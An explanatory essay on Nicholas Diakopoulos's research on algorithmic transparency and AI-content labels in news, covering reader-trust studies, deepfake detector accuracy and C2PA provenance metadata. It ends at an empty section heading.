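# Nicholas Diakopoulos on disclosing and labeling AI-generated content

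## What Diakopoulos says should be disclosed about an algorithm

Nicholas Diakopoulos is a professor of communication studies at Northwestern University, with a courtesy appointment in computer science. He studies computational journalism, the use of data and algorithms to find, write and distribute news. The Northwestern School of Communication lists algorithmic accountability and transparency among his active research projects. Harvard University Press published his book *Automating the News* in 2019. He began asking what news organizations should tell readers about their software well before AI systems could write an article or fake a voice. The framework he developed between 2014 and 2017 provides a way to measure how much a reader learns from an AI label.

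A label is a visible notice on a piece of content that AI made it or helped to make it. Labels are a form of direct disclosure, which the audience sees. Indirect disclosure is stored in the file for machines to read, as a watermark (a signal hidden in the pixels, sound or text) or as metadata (a record attached to the file). Both forms apply to synthetic media, which are text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. A deepfake is a piece of synthetic media that is realistic but false. Algorithmic transparency, a broader idea, means disclosing information about an algorithmic system so that outsiders can evaluate it and hold its makers to account.

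### Five kinds of information

The question of disclosure first arose with fairly simple software, a program from the firm Automated Insights that used structured data to write the thousands of company earnings stories the Associated Press published every quarter. In *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-making*, an article published in *ACM Queue* in 2015 and in *Communications of the ACM* in February 2016, Diakopoulos described a quick Google search that returned thousands of corrections to such stories. Some of the errors were harmless, such as the wrong location for a company, but in others the program had written that a firm missed its earnings expectations when it had beaten them. Readers could not tell whether bad data, a faulty inference or sloppy engineering had caused a mistake.

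Diakopoulos had not always put much weight on disclosure as the remedy. In *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, Diakopoulos (2014) saw three obstacles to it: trade secrets, the risk of manipulation, and the mental effort needed to understand complex systems. He proposed that journalists instead reverse-engineer algorithms, working out how a system behaves from its inputs and outputs. The following spring he was the lead organizer of a workshop at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism to find out what the makers of news algorithms could reasonably disclose themselves. Announcing the event, the NYU Center for Data Science noted that BuzzFeed's newly released editorial standards covered sourcing and corrections in detail but included nothing on data or algorithms.

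About 50 people from the news media and academia took part. They worked in moderated groups of 10 to 15 and spent an hour on each of three case studies, brainstorming what an organization might make public. The cases were automatically written news, simulation and prediction in storytelling (election forecasts, for example), and algorithmic curation, which includes recommending articles and moderating comments. Diakopoulos sorted the ideas into five categories.

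Human involvement covers the algorithm's purpose, the editorial process around it, and the people who control it and are accountable for it. Diakopoulos wanted those people named where possible, reasoning that they would then feel more responsible for what the system does. Under data, he listed accuracy, completeness, timeliness and how well a sample represents the population, along with how the data was collected, transformed and edited. A site that personalizes its news would also tell readers what personal information goes into their profiles. The model category includes the variables an algorithm uses, the weight it gives each one, and the assumptions its designers made.

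The inferencing category covers the quality of the output. An inference is whatever the system concludes, such as a classification or a prediction, and the relevant disclosures are error rates, margins of error, the balance of false positives and false negatives, and how the organization handles known errors. The remaining category, algorithmic presence, covers whether and when an algorithm is in use. Diakopoulos included whether a site is running A/B tests, in which different readers get different versions of a page, and what a filter has removed from view. Even the presence of an algorithm could be news to many people, since research he cited had found that most of the public did not know that an algorithm selected what appeared in Facebook's news feed.

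All of this reflects what the workshop's participants, professionals who build and study these systems, thought they could disclose. The workshop could not establish what ordinary readers want to know or would do with the information, a question Zier and Diakopoulos (2024) later took up for AI labels.

### From five categories to four layers

Diakopoulos and Koliska published the full analysis of the workshop in *Algorithmic Transparency in the News Media* (2017). They coded the transcripts and grouped the material into four layers: data, model, inference and interface. Three of these were also in the earlier list. They no longer treated human involvement as a separate category because they found that people were involved in every layer, picking the data, setting the thresholds and deciding which outputs to publish.

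Diakopoulos placed algorithmic presence in the interface layer. "Enabling Accountability of Algorithmic Media", his chapter in *Transparent Data Mining for Big and Small Data*, edited by Cerquitelli, Quercia and Pasquale (2017), lists the contents of each layer and reduces presence to one entry, a notification that an algorithm is "in use". The interface layer also includes an on/off switch and controls that let users change the inputs or weights. It covers how information reaches readers and what they can do with it, while the other layers hold the information itself. In these terms, an AI label is an interface element that gives readers very little information unless the publisher also discloses what belongs in the other layers.

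One case study in Diakopoulos's chapter shows that people can know an algorithm is present, and roughly what data it uses, and still be unable to explain its results. In February 2016 Google began to show a box of quotations from US presidential candidates, sorted by political issue, above its search results. By mid-May Diakopoulos and his colleagues had counted 299 quotations from Hillary Clinton and 160 from Donald Trump. A Google representative confirmed that an algorithm gathered the quotations from news articles in Google Search. The team counted the articles that Google News had indexed over one month and found 941 about Trump and 710 about Clinton, so a shortage of Trump stories did not seem to be the cause, and the team could not explain the imbalance. The representative also said that "several factors" decided the order of the issues, among them user interest and the way other organizations,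 such as OnTheIssues.org, rank them. The team tried to recreate that order from Google's public data on search interest but could not.

### Obstacles, and his replies to them

Diakopoulos and Koliska found two main reasons why so few organizations disclose more: they have little incentive to, and they worry about overwhelming readers with detail. The workshop participants also raised concerns about the cost of documenting and testing a system, the loss of trade secrets, and outsiders using what they learn about the criteria to game the system. Some feared the legal consequences of admitting error. Others pointed out that releasing poorly anonymized data could expose private individuals.

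Diakopoulos responded to concerns about trade secrets by saying that disclosing complete source code is "overkill in many if not most cases". Car makers publish crash-test results without explaining how they engineered their cars, and cities can post restaurant inspection scores without revealing recipes. He argued that the public needs a few key facts and benchmarks, meaning the system's results on a standard test. He proposed applying the same idea to government algorithms through a Freedom of Information Processing Act. Under it, members of the public could submit test data, and the agency would have to run the data through its algorithm and return the results. Someone could submit two records identical except for race and compare the outcomes without seeing the code.

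Diakopoulos thought people overstated the danger of gaming. If a criterion doesn't depend on anything people can change, disclosing it gives them nothing to exploit. Some gaming would even do good. If everyone knew how credit agencies calculate scores, people could raise theirs only by managing their money responsibly. This argument is weaker for news, because the criteria behind recommendations and search rankings often depend on things people can change, and those most eager to learn them include spammers and propagandists. Diakopoulos partly allowed for this by calling for features that are hard to manipulate and for threat modeling, in which designers consider how someone might abuse each disclosure and who would gain.

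Diakopoulos spent about five hours writing a transparency disclosure for a new product at a data analytics startup, including an interview with an engineer. That is little time, but it is his only data point on the time required, and he acknowledged that a system that changes often needs its disclosure updated too.

To address information overload, Diakopoulos proposed disclosing in tiers, with a short, simple account for everyone and increasing detail for those who want it. He also said that, when choosing what to include, the discloser should ask what decision a user has to make, which facts would improve that decision, and what the worst outcome is if the user decides badly. Information can be left out if it neither bears on a decision nor adds to public understanding of the system.

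### The tennis investigation

His main example of tiered disclosure came from BuzzFeed, whose standards had not mentioned algorithms a year before. In January 2016 BuzzFeed News published "The Tennis Racket", an investigation of match-fixing in professional tennis. The reporters compared the odds at the start and end of betting on matches played between 2009 and September 2015. They treated a match as suspicious if the odds moved by more than 10 percent, since that suggested some bettors knew something the bookmakers did not. They then ran simulations, taking the bookmakers' opening odds as accurate, and found 15 players who had lost such matches more often than chance would readily explain. BuzzFeed named none of them, because the statistics could not prove that anyone had thrown a match.

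BuzzFeed explained its method at three levels of detail. The main story linked to a light explainer with short paragraphs and animated images, the explainer linked to a detailed methodology on the code-sharing site GitHub, and that page linked to the annotated source code. A curious fan could stop at the explainer, while a tennis investigator could run the code on private betting records. Diakopoulos admired the design but found gaps when he compared it with his four layers. BuzzFeed did not name the seven bookmakers whose data it used, although the website it drew on listed more than 80. It justified the 10 percent threshold by citing discussions with unnamed sports-betting investigators, and it published no analysis of its errors.

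The omissions did not protect the players. A group of Stanford undergraduates collected the odds again from the original website, with the names attached, and matched them to BuzzFeed's anonymized data using the other fields in each record. They identified all 15 players and published their names. They did this fairly quickly, even though they were unsure which seven bookmakers BuzzFeed had used.

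In an essay for the Columbia Journalism Review, Diakopoulos wrote that BuzzFeed had "not necessarily" been too open. He speculated that it withheld the names because its lead reporter worked in London, where it is considerably easier to sue for libel than in the United States. If he was right, publishing the method let others who were less exposed to lawsuits, and willing to take the legal risk, supply the names.

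That is ingenious, but it doesn't account for the players. Diakopoulos said he was setting aside whether the published information could cause actual harm. That harm is hard to set aside when fifteen people could be identified and BuzzFeed itself said the evidence against them was only suggestive. The case also shows that tiers spare casual readers the technical detail but don't keep it from determined ones, since every tier is public. The players could be identified because BuzzFeed released individual records along with a method precise enough to repeat. It could have explained its procedure and reported only totals, though its findings would then have been harder for others to check. No one had tested whether tiers help casual readers, either. Diakopoulos noted in the chapter that researchers still had to find out how often people open each level and what they get from it.

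### Why transparency is no silver bullet

Diakopoulos wrote in both the chapter and the *Columbia Journalism Review* essay that transparency is "not a silver bullet." Disclosure lets outsiders check a judgment that a newsroom or its software has made, but somebody still has to do the checking and somebody has to be able to act on the result. He therefore placed transparency alongside press councils, codes of conduct and media criticism, and accepted that other interests will sometimes outweigh it.

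Ananny and Crawford went further in *Seeing without knowing*. They attacked the assumption that seeing inside a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it, and they set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Diakopoulos is less open to this criticism than an advocate of publishing all source code would be, because he asks for test results and the names of the people responsible, which an outsider can use without understanding how the system works. But his model only lists things to disclose, so a reader who discovers a 10 percent error rate gains no power to have it lowered.

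A more practical difficulty is that organizations choose what to disclose, and they use disclosure to manage the impression they make. Diakopoulos wrote in the ACM article that he was "enough of a pragmatist not to expect voluntary compliance" where the facts would embarrass them. For such cases he looked to regulation that compels disclosure, or at least to routine audits. His example was credit scoring. Article 50 of the EU AI Act has since created disclosure duties for some AI-generated content. Where no law applies, he turned to the adversarial reporting he had proposed in 2014. He had tried it on Uber, analyzing a month of its prices in Washington, D.C. Uber publicly defended surge pricing by saying it brought more drivers onto the road, but his data indicated that it mostly moved drivers already on the road to other neighborhoods.

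If Diakopoulos is right about incentives, newsrooms will be more willing to disclose that they use AI, and what good they hope to do with it, than to publish its error rates. The first two disclosures carry little risk, while newsrooms with the worst error rates have the most reason to withhold them.

### An example: the AI-written summary

The following example and its figures are invented and do not come from Diakopoulos. A local newspaper publishes a long article on the city budget. A language model wrote the three-sentence summary above the article, which is labeled "AI-generated". The table applies Diakopoulos's five categories to that summary.

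| Category | What the newspaper could disclose | Does the label cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | The digital editor introduced summaries for people reading on phones. A duty editor checks each one before publication and answers for mistakes. | No |
| Data | The only input is the article as it stood at 9:40 a.m. Later corrections to the article do not carry over. | No |
| Model | A commercial language model, with instructions to write three sentences and leave out quotations. The paper does not use it for court reports. | No |
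| Inferencing | Editors checked 200 summaries in the spring and found factual errors in 6 of them (3 percent). Four of the 6 were wrong figures. | No |
| Algorithmic presence | AI wrote the summary. A reporter wrote the article below it. | Yes, though not which part of the page AI wrote |

The reader has to decide whether to rely on the summary or read the article, and the worst likely outcome is that someone goes to a council meeting with the wrong tax figure. The inferencing row is the most useful for that decision because it shows that errors are rare but tend to be in the numbers. The duty editor's check matters too. A second line under the label could include both facts and a link to the rest. If the label is only "AI-generated", the reader knows that software wrote the sentences but has to guess whether the tax figure is right.

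## How labels on AI-generated news affect readers' trust

Readers who have to guess what "AI-generated" means may guess wrong. In *Labeling AI-Generated News Content* (2024), a short literature review, Zier and Diakopoulos consider the consequences. Some of their evidence comes from research on fact-checking labels because there were still few studies of AI labels.

Journalists regard transparency as part of being accountable to readers. Many newsrooms have written it into their AI guidelines, but the guidelines are vaguer about how to put it into practice. Nordic AI Journalism, an industry network, recommends disclosure when AI has had "significant journalistic impact" but leaves each publisher to decide what is significant.

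Citing Diakopoulos and Koliska's 2017 paper, Zier and Diakopoulos call labeling "more straightforward" than disclosing details of the data, models and inferences, because a label indicates only that AI is present or in use. Newsrooms expect labels to help readers judge what they are reading, but labels can do that only if readers understand them as the newsroom intended. Otherwise, Zier and Diakopoulos argue, the disclosure is meaningless and could lower the trust it was supposed to build.

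### What a label is for

Drawing on earlier work by Epstein and colleagues, Zier and Diakopoulos describe two purposes that labels can serve. A process label describes how content was made, regardless of whether it is true. A misleading-content label warns that content may deceive, whether or not AI made it. An accurate article translated by AI might get a process label, while a photograph doctored by hand would need a misleading-content label.

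The public may not distinguish AI-generated content from misleading content. Zier and Diakopoulos cite a survey that found strong support for labeling AI-generated content, but the support seemed to be about misleading content, which the survey did not separate from AI-generated content in general. If a newsroom labels an accurate story to disclose that AI helped produce it, readers could therefore take the label as a warning.

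Process labels also make poor warnings. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans in which the labels did not make messages less persuasive.

### How labels backfire

Pennycook and colleagues found in 2019 that when only some fake headlines carried warnings, the rest seemed more accurate to readers. This is called the implied truth effect. Zier and Diakopoulos suspect that something similar could happen in a newsroom that labels only its AI content. Readers might conclude that the unlabeled articles are of a different quality, even if editors checked everything with equal care. This is an extrapolation, since an AI label isn't a warning that the content is false.

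Readers may also assume that AI did all the work. Altay and Gilardi, whose research Zier and Diakopoulos cite, tested this by giving people different definitions of "AI-generated". These ranged from the weakest, in which AI had only improved the clarity and style, to the strongest, in which it had chosen the topic and written the entire article. According to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*, people were skeptical only if they got the strongest definition or none.

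A new label attracts attention, but over time readers may get used to it and stop noticing it. Those who do notice it may think less of the journalist. Zier and Diakopoulos cite research by Rae (2024) in which people who learned that AI had been involved thought less of the content's creator but not of the content. A label with that effect does not help readers judge the article.

News outlets that don't disclose their use of AI also risk criticism. Critics attacked the technology site CNET and the local news publisher Hoodline for not being open about how much of their content came from AI. The Verge reported on CNET's AI-written stories in January 2023, and Gazetteer SF reported in 2024 that Hoodline was using AI to generate profiles of journalists as well as news. Zier and Diakopoulos take the criticism as a sign that readers expect some labeling, although they say the reaction was limited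 to the outlets' own readers and others with a stake. The two cases don't show how much disclosure would have satisfied those readers.

### The advice

Zier and Diakopoulos want a newsroom to decide, before it designs a label, whether the goal is to explain how it made the content, to keep people from being misled, or both. They suggest that saying how AI was used could work better than only saying that it was used, though they accept that the detail demands more effort from readers. They worry that a label naming AI as the "generator" could let the journalist avoid responsibility for the story by blaming the software. They also recommend showing what the human editors did, which makes it harder to shift the blame and could stop readers from assuming that the journalist "just pressed send".

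They write that labeling has been shown to increase trust in the journalistic process, a more optimistic conclusion than their evidence supports. The most favorable results in their review come from fact-checking labels, while the studies they cite on AI labels mostly found a loss of trust.

### Trust in labeled news

One of those studies was an early version of Toff and Simon's *Or they could just not use it?* In the experiment, 1,483 Americans recruited online each read one of three stories written by a startup's AI system, about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. All the stories appeared under the name of an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. Toff and Simon randomly varied whether the story had an AI label and whether it ended with a list of the articles the system had drawn on.

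On a scale from 0 to 10, readers rated the outlet's trustworthiness 5.9 on average without the label and 5.5 with it, a statistically significant but small difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The label made almost no difference to how fair or accurate they thought the article was (accuracy averaged 2.03 with it and 2.06 without, on a four-point scale). Readers trusted the outlet less without finding more fault with the story, much as Zier and Diakopoulos had feared.

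The source list largely offset the loss of trust caused by the AI label, though it did not significantly raise trust by itself. In Diakopoulos's earlier framework, a source list belongs under data. Unlike an AI label, it gives readers something they can check.

More than 80 percent of participants said news organizations should tell people when they use AI, yet labels lowered trust. Toff and Simon call this the "dilemma of AI disclosure". The drop was largest among people who already trusted the news and knew how journalism works, the readers an outlet most needs to keep. But participants were judging an outlet they had never heard of, whose name may have made some of them think of AI even without a label.

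Later studies disagree about whether labels reduce trust in the story or in the publisher. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects. Merle, Schneider and Krueger, in *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026), found nearly the opposite of Toff and Simon's result. They showed 415 Americans a short fashion story, either from Reuters or on a marketing firm's blog, and labeled it "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". On a seven-point scale, the message's credibility averaged 3.85 for "generated", 4.41 for "assisted" and 5.03 for "influenced". The wording did not significantly affect the source's credibility. Reuters, unlike Intelligent Press, already had a reputation, which may partly explain the difference.

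The large differences between the three words support the advice to be specific about what AI did. They don't show that a well-chosen word keeps a label from lowering trust, because every participant saw an AI label of some kind. A footnote also explained the terms, and people had edited even the "generated" version, yet it still scored lowest. A newsroom also can't simply pick the word readers like best, because "AI-influenced" is misleading if AI wrote the story.

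### Whether explanations help

*How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* (2025) came closer to testing all of the advice. Trusting News, which trains journalists to earn their audiences' trust, worked on it with Benjamin Toff and 10 newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. The newsrooms wrote disclosures for real stories, following guidelines that suggested explaining how and why they had used AI and what human oversight there was. Each disclosure included an invitation to take a survey. Of the readers who took it, 42 percent said they were less likely to trust the story after seeing the disclosure, and 30 percent said they were more likely to. The respondents had chosen to take part, so people with strong feelings about AI were probably overrepresented.

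Trusting News and Toff also ran an experiment with 3,995 people, again using an invented outlet. Some people read only that AI was used. Longer disclosures added how it was used, then that a human had reviewed the work, and then why AI was used. The more the label explained, the more confidence people had in the outlet and the more comfortable they were with the label. But even with the fullest explanation, people had less confidence in the outlet than when there was no label or when the label said that no AI had been used.

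This result matters most for Zier and Diakopoulos's advice. A newsroom that discloses its use of AI does better to explain what the AI did and who checked it, though the explanation is unlikely to restore all the trust lost through disclosure. The explanations helped mainly with people who already trusted the news, while those who distrusted it had little confidence in the outlet whatever the label said.

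Disclosing that AI had transcribed interviews or analyzed documents caused a small but significant drop in trust. The drop for using AI to write a first draft was not significant, which is hard to explain because drafting gives AI a much larger role in the story. Trusting News ran another experiment with 2,008 people, using articles from Swiss Info and USA TODAY and naming the outlets. Disclosing AI translation made virtually no difference to trust, and the decline for AI summaries was not significant. These disclosures also linked to the outlets' AI policies, so the milder reaction could have come from the link, the familiar names or the tasks themselves.

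In *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) tested task-specific disclosures in an experiment with 683 people. Being specific can limit the loss of trust, but every disclosure they tested lowered the perceived trustworthiness of the news, some more than others.

One small study suggests that more detailed disclosures can lower readers' trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and analyzed the answers of 34. Everyone first read four articles with no disclosure. One group then read articles with a one-line disclosure, and the other read articles with a detailed disclosure close to what Zier and Diakopoulos recommend. The detailed version described what AI had done, confirmed that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

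| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Chose to check the source, per article | 31% | 42% | 46% |

The drop in article trust came from lifestyle stories, which scored 9.18 with the detailed disclosure and 9.94 with none. Trust in political stories was nearly the same across the three conditions. The overall fall in subscriptions was just short of statistical significance, but it was significant when the detailed text disclosed heavy use of AI. The extra source-checking is less clearly a sign of distrust, since participants cited interest in the topic more often than trust as their reason for checking.

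With 34 people, a few different answers could change the results. The detailed disclosures also described more use of AI. In one pair, the short version mentioned only that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process", while the long one listed content structuring, language refinement and fact-check suggestions. Readers may have been reacting to those tasks rather than to the length of the text. This could help explain why detail lowered trust here but raised it in the larger Trusting News experiment, where the more detailed versions all described the same use of AI more fully.

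Even so, 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed disclosure. Cools, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency is More Than a Label*, found similar preferences among 21 Dutch citizens in three focus groups in the summer of 2024. Participants wanted easily visible labels, preferably at the top of the article. Some wanted the label to reflect how much AI had done, with more disclosure for political news than for sports and little or none for proofreading. They also doubted that people would notice a small icon, and one wondered whether a label might scare readers away from the article.

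These requests fit the advice well, but the groups' distrust may be partly due to the examples they saw. The researchers took the examples from websites that the ratings company NewsGuard had flagged as AI-generated news, and one was a story about Volodymyr Zelenskyy buying a yacht with American aid money. Readers needed to know whether that story was true, and they could not have learned that from a process label.

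The Financial Times already varies its disclosures in much the way the Dutch participants suggested. For *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum*, Lohn and Simon (2025) interviewed 12 of its senior managers and found that it uses stronger labels for features that run without a human check than for AI-assisted work that a journalist has edited. Liz Lohn was in charge of AI products at the newspaper, so this is partly an insider's account. The study explains the newspaper's labeling choices but does not establish how readers respond to them.

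### Disclosing at a cost

Felix Simon, who worked on both the trust experiment and the Financial Times study, doubts that any of this will rescue trust in news. In *Neither humans-in-the-loop nor transparency labels will save the news media*, he argues that trust depends heavily on things like partisanship, habit and familiarity with a brand, which a label can't change. He compares responsible AI measures to airbags, which can avert the worst but are little use in a car with failing brakes. He also has reservations about human review. Tired editors may approve whatever the software produces. Only a third of people in a six-country survey thought that journalists always or often check AI output, and a line saying that an editor reviewed the story won't reassure readers who don't believe it.

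Organizations still have a self-interested reason to disclose AI use, because being found out can be worse. In *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, preliminary results showed no significant loss of credibility when a byline named AI from the start, but both the content and the source lost credibility when readers learned later about concealed AI use. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) tested public health messages on 1,500 people. Disclosing AI use at the outset made the messages less credible, and people retained 17 percent less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. Revealing the AI use afterward badly damaged trust in the source.

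This reason to disclose depends on how likely a publisher is to get caught. People in the health experiment did not suspect AI when the writing was of professional quality and nobody told them about it. Given these results, a publisher confident of keeping its secret could decide not to disclose. Some may already be tempted. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes a memo in which Business Insider's editor-in-chief told staff they could draft stories with AI, possibly without telling readers.

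The other reply to Simon is that disclosure is worthwhile even if trust falls. Trusting News argues this in *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)*, noting that 94 percent of people in its earlier research wanted newsrooms to be transparent about AI and that journalism's ethics codes support disclosure.

Diakopoulos's work suggests accountability as a different reason to disclose AI use even when disclosure lowers trust, though he has not made that argument in these terms. He and Zier treat labels as a way for newsrooms to be accountable, and they note that a fact-check can serve accountability even if it changes few minds. They never say that newsrooms should disclose at the expense of trust. That inference rests on his earlier case for algorithmic transparency. On that view, a reader who trusts an outlet less after learning how it uses AI may be judging it soundly.

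Accountability is a better argument for detailed disclosure than for a short label. Diakopoulos's tiers seem to offer both, and eight of the 11 people who preferred one line in Prajod and colleagues' study suggested something similar. But when Trusting News tested disclosures that appeared only if readers hovered over a label, 44 percent of people noticed them, compared with more than 80 percent for disclosures in the sidebar or at the bottom of the article. Trusting News suggests that disclosures people have to click on could be a "happy medium" because they attract less unwanted attention. Such disclosures may protect trust, but partly because many readers would never learn that AI was involved.

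## Verifying synthetic media and tracing its origin

A person who fakes a video to deceive people has no reason to label it, so someone else has to work out that it is fake. In 2018, BuzzFeed published a video of Barack Obama making out-of-character remarks. An algorithm had generated it from a recording of the actor Jordan Peele impersonating Obama. A few weeks later, in *Reporting in a Machine Reality* (May 2018), an essay for the Columbia Journalism Review, Diakopoulos set out what journalists and platforms could do about such fakes.

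### The 2018 proposals

Diakopoulos wanted newsrooms and journalism schools to train reporters in media forensics. Reporters would learn to look for reflections and vanishing points that don't fit the scene, or irregular pixel colors where someone has spliced two images together. In the synthesized video of the time, mouths sometimes flickered and eyes looked glazed. Tips like these go out of date quickly. By 2021, when he and the ethicist Deborah Johnson wrote *What To Do About Deepfakes* for Communications of the ACM, newer methods could produce convincing eyes.

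Reporters would also need software to detect signs of fakery they couldn't see. One method detected the slight reddening of a face each time the heart pumps blood. Most of these methods were still research prototypes, and Diakopoulos wanted them turned into cheap tools for reporters' daily work. He thought the platforms should help, since they had money and researchers and often hosted the fakes. Facebook and YouTube could run a detector on videos and visibly mark the ones it flagged as suspect. They would have to explain what the mark meant. They could also let users hide marked videos, and could give journalists free access to the detector.

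A mark that a platform adds to somebody else's video based on a detector's estimate would be less certain than a newsroom's own AI label, because the newsroom knows how it made the article.

Forensic methods are hard to use and often inconclusive, so Diakopoulos wanted journalists to check the context of an upload as well. A suspiciously compelling image deserves more doubt if it comes from an account created the day before, with followers that look like bots. He also wanted newsrooms to write down their procedures for checking synthetic media, much as Storyful and Bellingcat had done for social media posts. Newsrooms would then publish these procedures and publicly commit to following them. He had already asked for the same kind of openness about news algorithms.

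### Detectors outside the laboratory

The essay cited a research project called FaceForensics, whose software could tell real videos of faces from fake ones with 98.1 percent accuracy. That figure is now mainly of historical interest. Detectors still do very well on research datasets, but much worse on material from the internet. According to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), one recent detector has an AUC of around 99 percent on FaceForensics++, the project's later dataset, but 80 to 81 percent on a collection called WildDeepfake. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item, so 50 percent is no better than guessing.

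In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, drawn from a database of political deepfakes and disputed real media. No detector from a university or a government program had an AUC above 75 percent. Commercial products did better on images, and Reality Defender classified 93.5 percent correctly. On videos, the three commercial products classified between 45 and 77 percent correctly. About four in five of the videos were fake, so labeling every video fake would have been more accurate than using any of the three. Several companies advertised accuracy above 98 percent, yet four of the tools scored below 65 percent.

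Deepfake detectors also did poorly in other tests. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) made more than 500,000 fake images with up-to-date methods, and fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 60 percent. JPEG compression could significantly reduce performance, which matters because platforms compress uploads. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90 percent accuracy on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a set of fakes that people had shared on social media.

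In the first tests on Deepfake-Eval-2024, three open-source detectors were 61 to 69 percent accurate, and the best commercial one was 82 percent accurate. Free tools may be able to do better. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) reached 81 percent by better tuning the settings of a simple open-source method, though few newsrooms have staff who could do that.

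Reporters also have trouble using the results. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop in New York that June for journalists, researchers and technologists. Many of the reporters said a 70 percent confidence rating that an image is not AI-generated didn't help them. They wanted a yes or no, and often couldn't explain the number to readers because the tool gave no reasons for it.

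A yes-or-no answer would be easier to use but no more reliable, because someone still has to choose the score at which the tool labels something fake. Lin and colleagues found that this choice can greatly affect accuracy. Among the three commercial products, Hive Moderation's detector had the highest AUC on videos, at 78 percent, but the lowest accuracy, at 45 percent. Choosing a better cutoff requires examples known to be real or fake, which a reporter looking at a new video doesn't have. A score of 70 percent is better treated as one clue among several, which is how Diakopoulos described forensic evidence in 2018.

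Checks on context have held up better than the hope for accurate detectors, partly because they also apply to media that nobody has faked, such as a real photograph with a false caption, which even a perfect detector would pass. CNTI's *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes*, a primer from a journalism research center, reports that many fact-checkers consider real images and recordings taken out of context a more serious threat than deepfakes.

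Weak detectors also undermine the proposal that platforms mark fake videos. A platform that relied on such detectors would mark some real videos as fake and miss many fakes. Viewers could then find the missed fakes more believable because they carry no mark, which is known as the implied truth effect.

### Deepfakes in elections

In *Anticipating and addressing the ethical implications of deepfakes*, Diakopoulos and Johnson (2021) wrote eight fictional scenarios about deepfakes in the 2020 US presidential election and used them to identify possible harms and responses. This method can expose a problem before it occurs, but it can't show how common the problem will be. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of AI in politics in Taiwan and India, describes deceptive deepfakes as rarer in the 2024 elections than researchers had expected, with several important exceptions.

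Diakopoulos and Johnson found potential harms to voters, to candidates and to the integrity of the election. The harms to candidates included "persona plagiarism", their term for using a person's likeness to attribute words or actions to that person. They discussed four responses: media literacy, ways for the people depicted to defend themselves, verification, and moderating the publicity that fakes receive.

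Nieman Lab's *How could deepfakes impact the 2020 U.S. elections?* (2019) includes an early version of a scenario in which a veterans' group makes a video promoting the Democratic candidate Seth Moulton. Most of the footage is ordinary, but one clip is a synthesized scene of Moulton saving members of his platoon in Iraq. The group doesn't disclose this, and some viewers think a reporter filmed the rescue. Diakopoulos and Johnson asked whether and how the group should disclose the synthesis when only part of the video is synthetic, but left the question open. A label on the whole video could cast doubt on the real footage, while a label on the clip alone would be easy to cut out.

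Another early scenario concerns provenance, the record of where content came from and how it was changed. In it, someone leaks fake audio of Bernie Sanders insulting Iowans, and the Sanders campaign responds with a complete recording of the event. Diakopoulos and Johnson asked how listeners could know which recording was real. In their Communications of the ACM column, they suggested watermarking and blockchain, among other techniques, to protect people from malicious deepfakes, but did not say which would work best.

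### When a label gets left behind

Even an accurate label may get separated from the content. Zier and Diakopoulos asked what happens if each publisher or platform does its own labeling and someone reposts a news site's story elsewhere. A line of text above the article stays on the original page, so readers of the copy don't see it. In one sentence of their conclusion, Zier and Diakopoulos suggested that newsrooms might need to combine labels with indirect disclosure, such as watermarks or metadata, but they did not work out how.

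The best-known system for metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program that supports the standard attaches a manifest to the file. The manifest can record who or what made the file, when and where, and what edits followed. The camera or program also calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and signs the manifest with a cryptographic key. Anyone with the right software can check the signature and recalculate the hash to see whether the manifest or the file has changed.

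The manifest is easy to lose because many platforms remove metadata from uploads. Saving an image in another format changes the hash even if the picture looks the same, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains, and an attacker can replace a manifest with one that makes different claims. The standard also lets the hash skip certain parts of the file, so it doesn't detect every change, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026).

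An intact manifest shows which key signed the claims and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are true. Schellmann and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school. A manifest could help establish that a camera took the picture, but the New York Times still had to ask experts whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile.

An AI generator builds a watermark into the content itself, so the mark can survive even if someone strips the metadata. A matching detector can then find it, unless heavy editing or compression has damaged it. Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media Policy* adds that people with technical skill can exploit watermarks and metadata to make a real image look synthetic or a synthetic one look real. The EU AI Act requires AI output to be marked, but someone who wants to deceive can look for a generator that adds no mark.

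Finding a watermark in an image is strong evidence that AI was involved, but an image without a detectable watermark may still be AI-generated. In July 2026, a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support went viral, and detection tools identified it by its invisible watermark. Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026) recount in *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* that McConnell's office released a real photograph a few days later. Some tools found no trace of AI in it and others gave a low probability that AI was involved, but none could prove that the picture was genuine.

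### C2PA in practice

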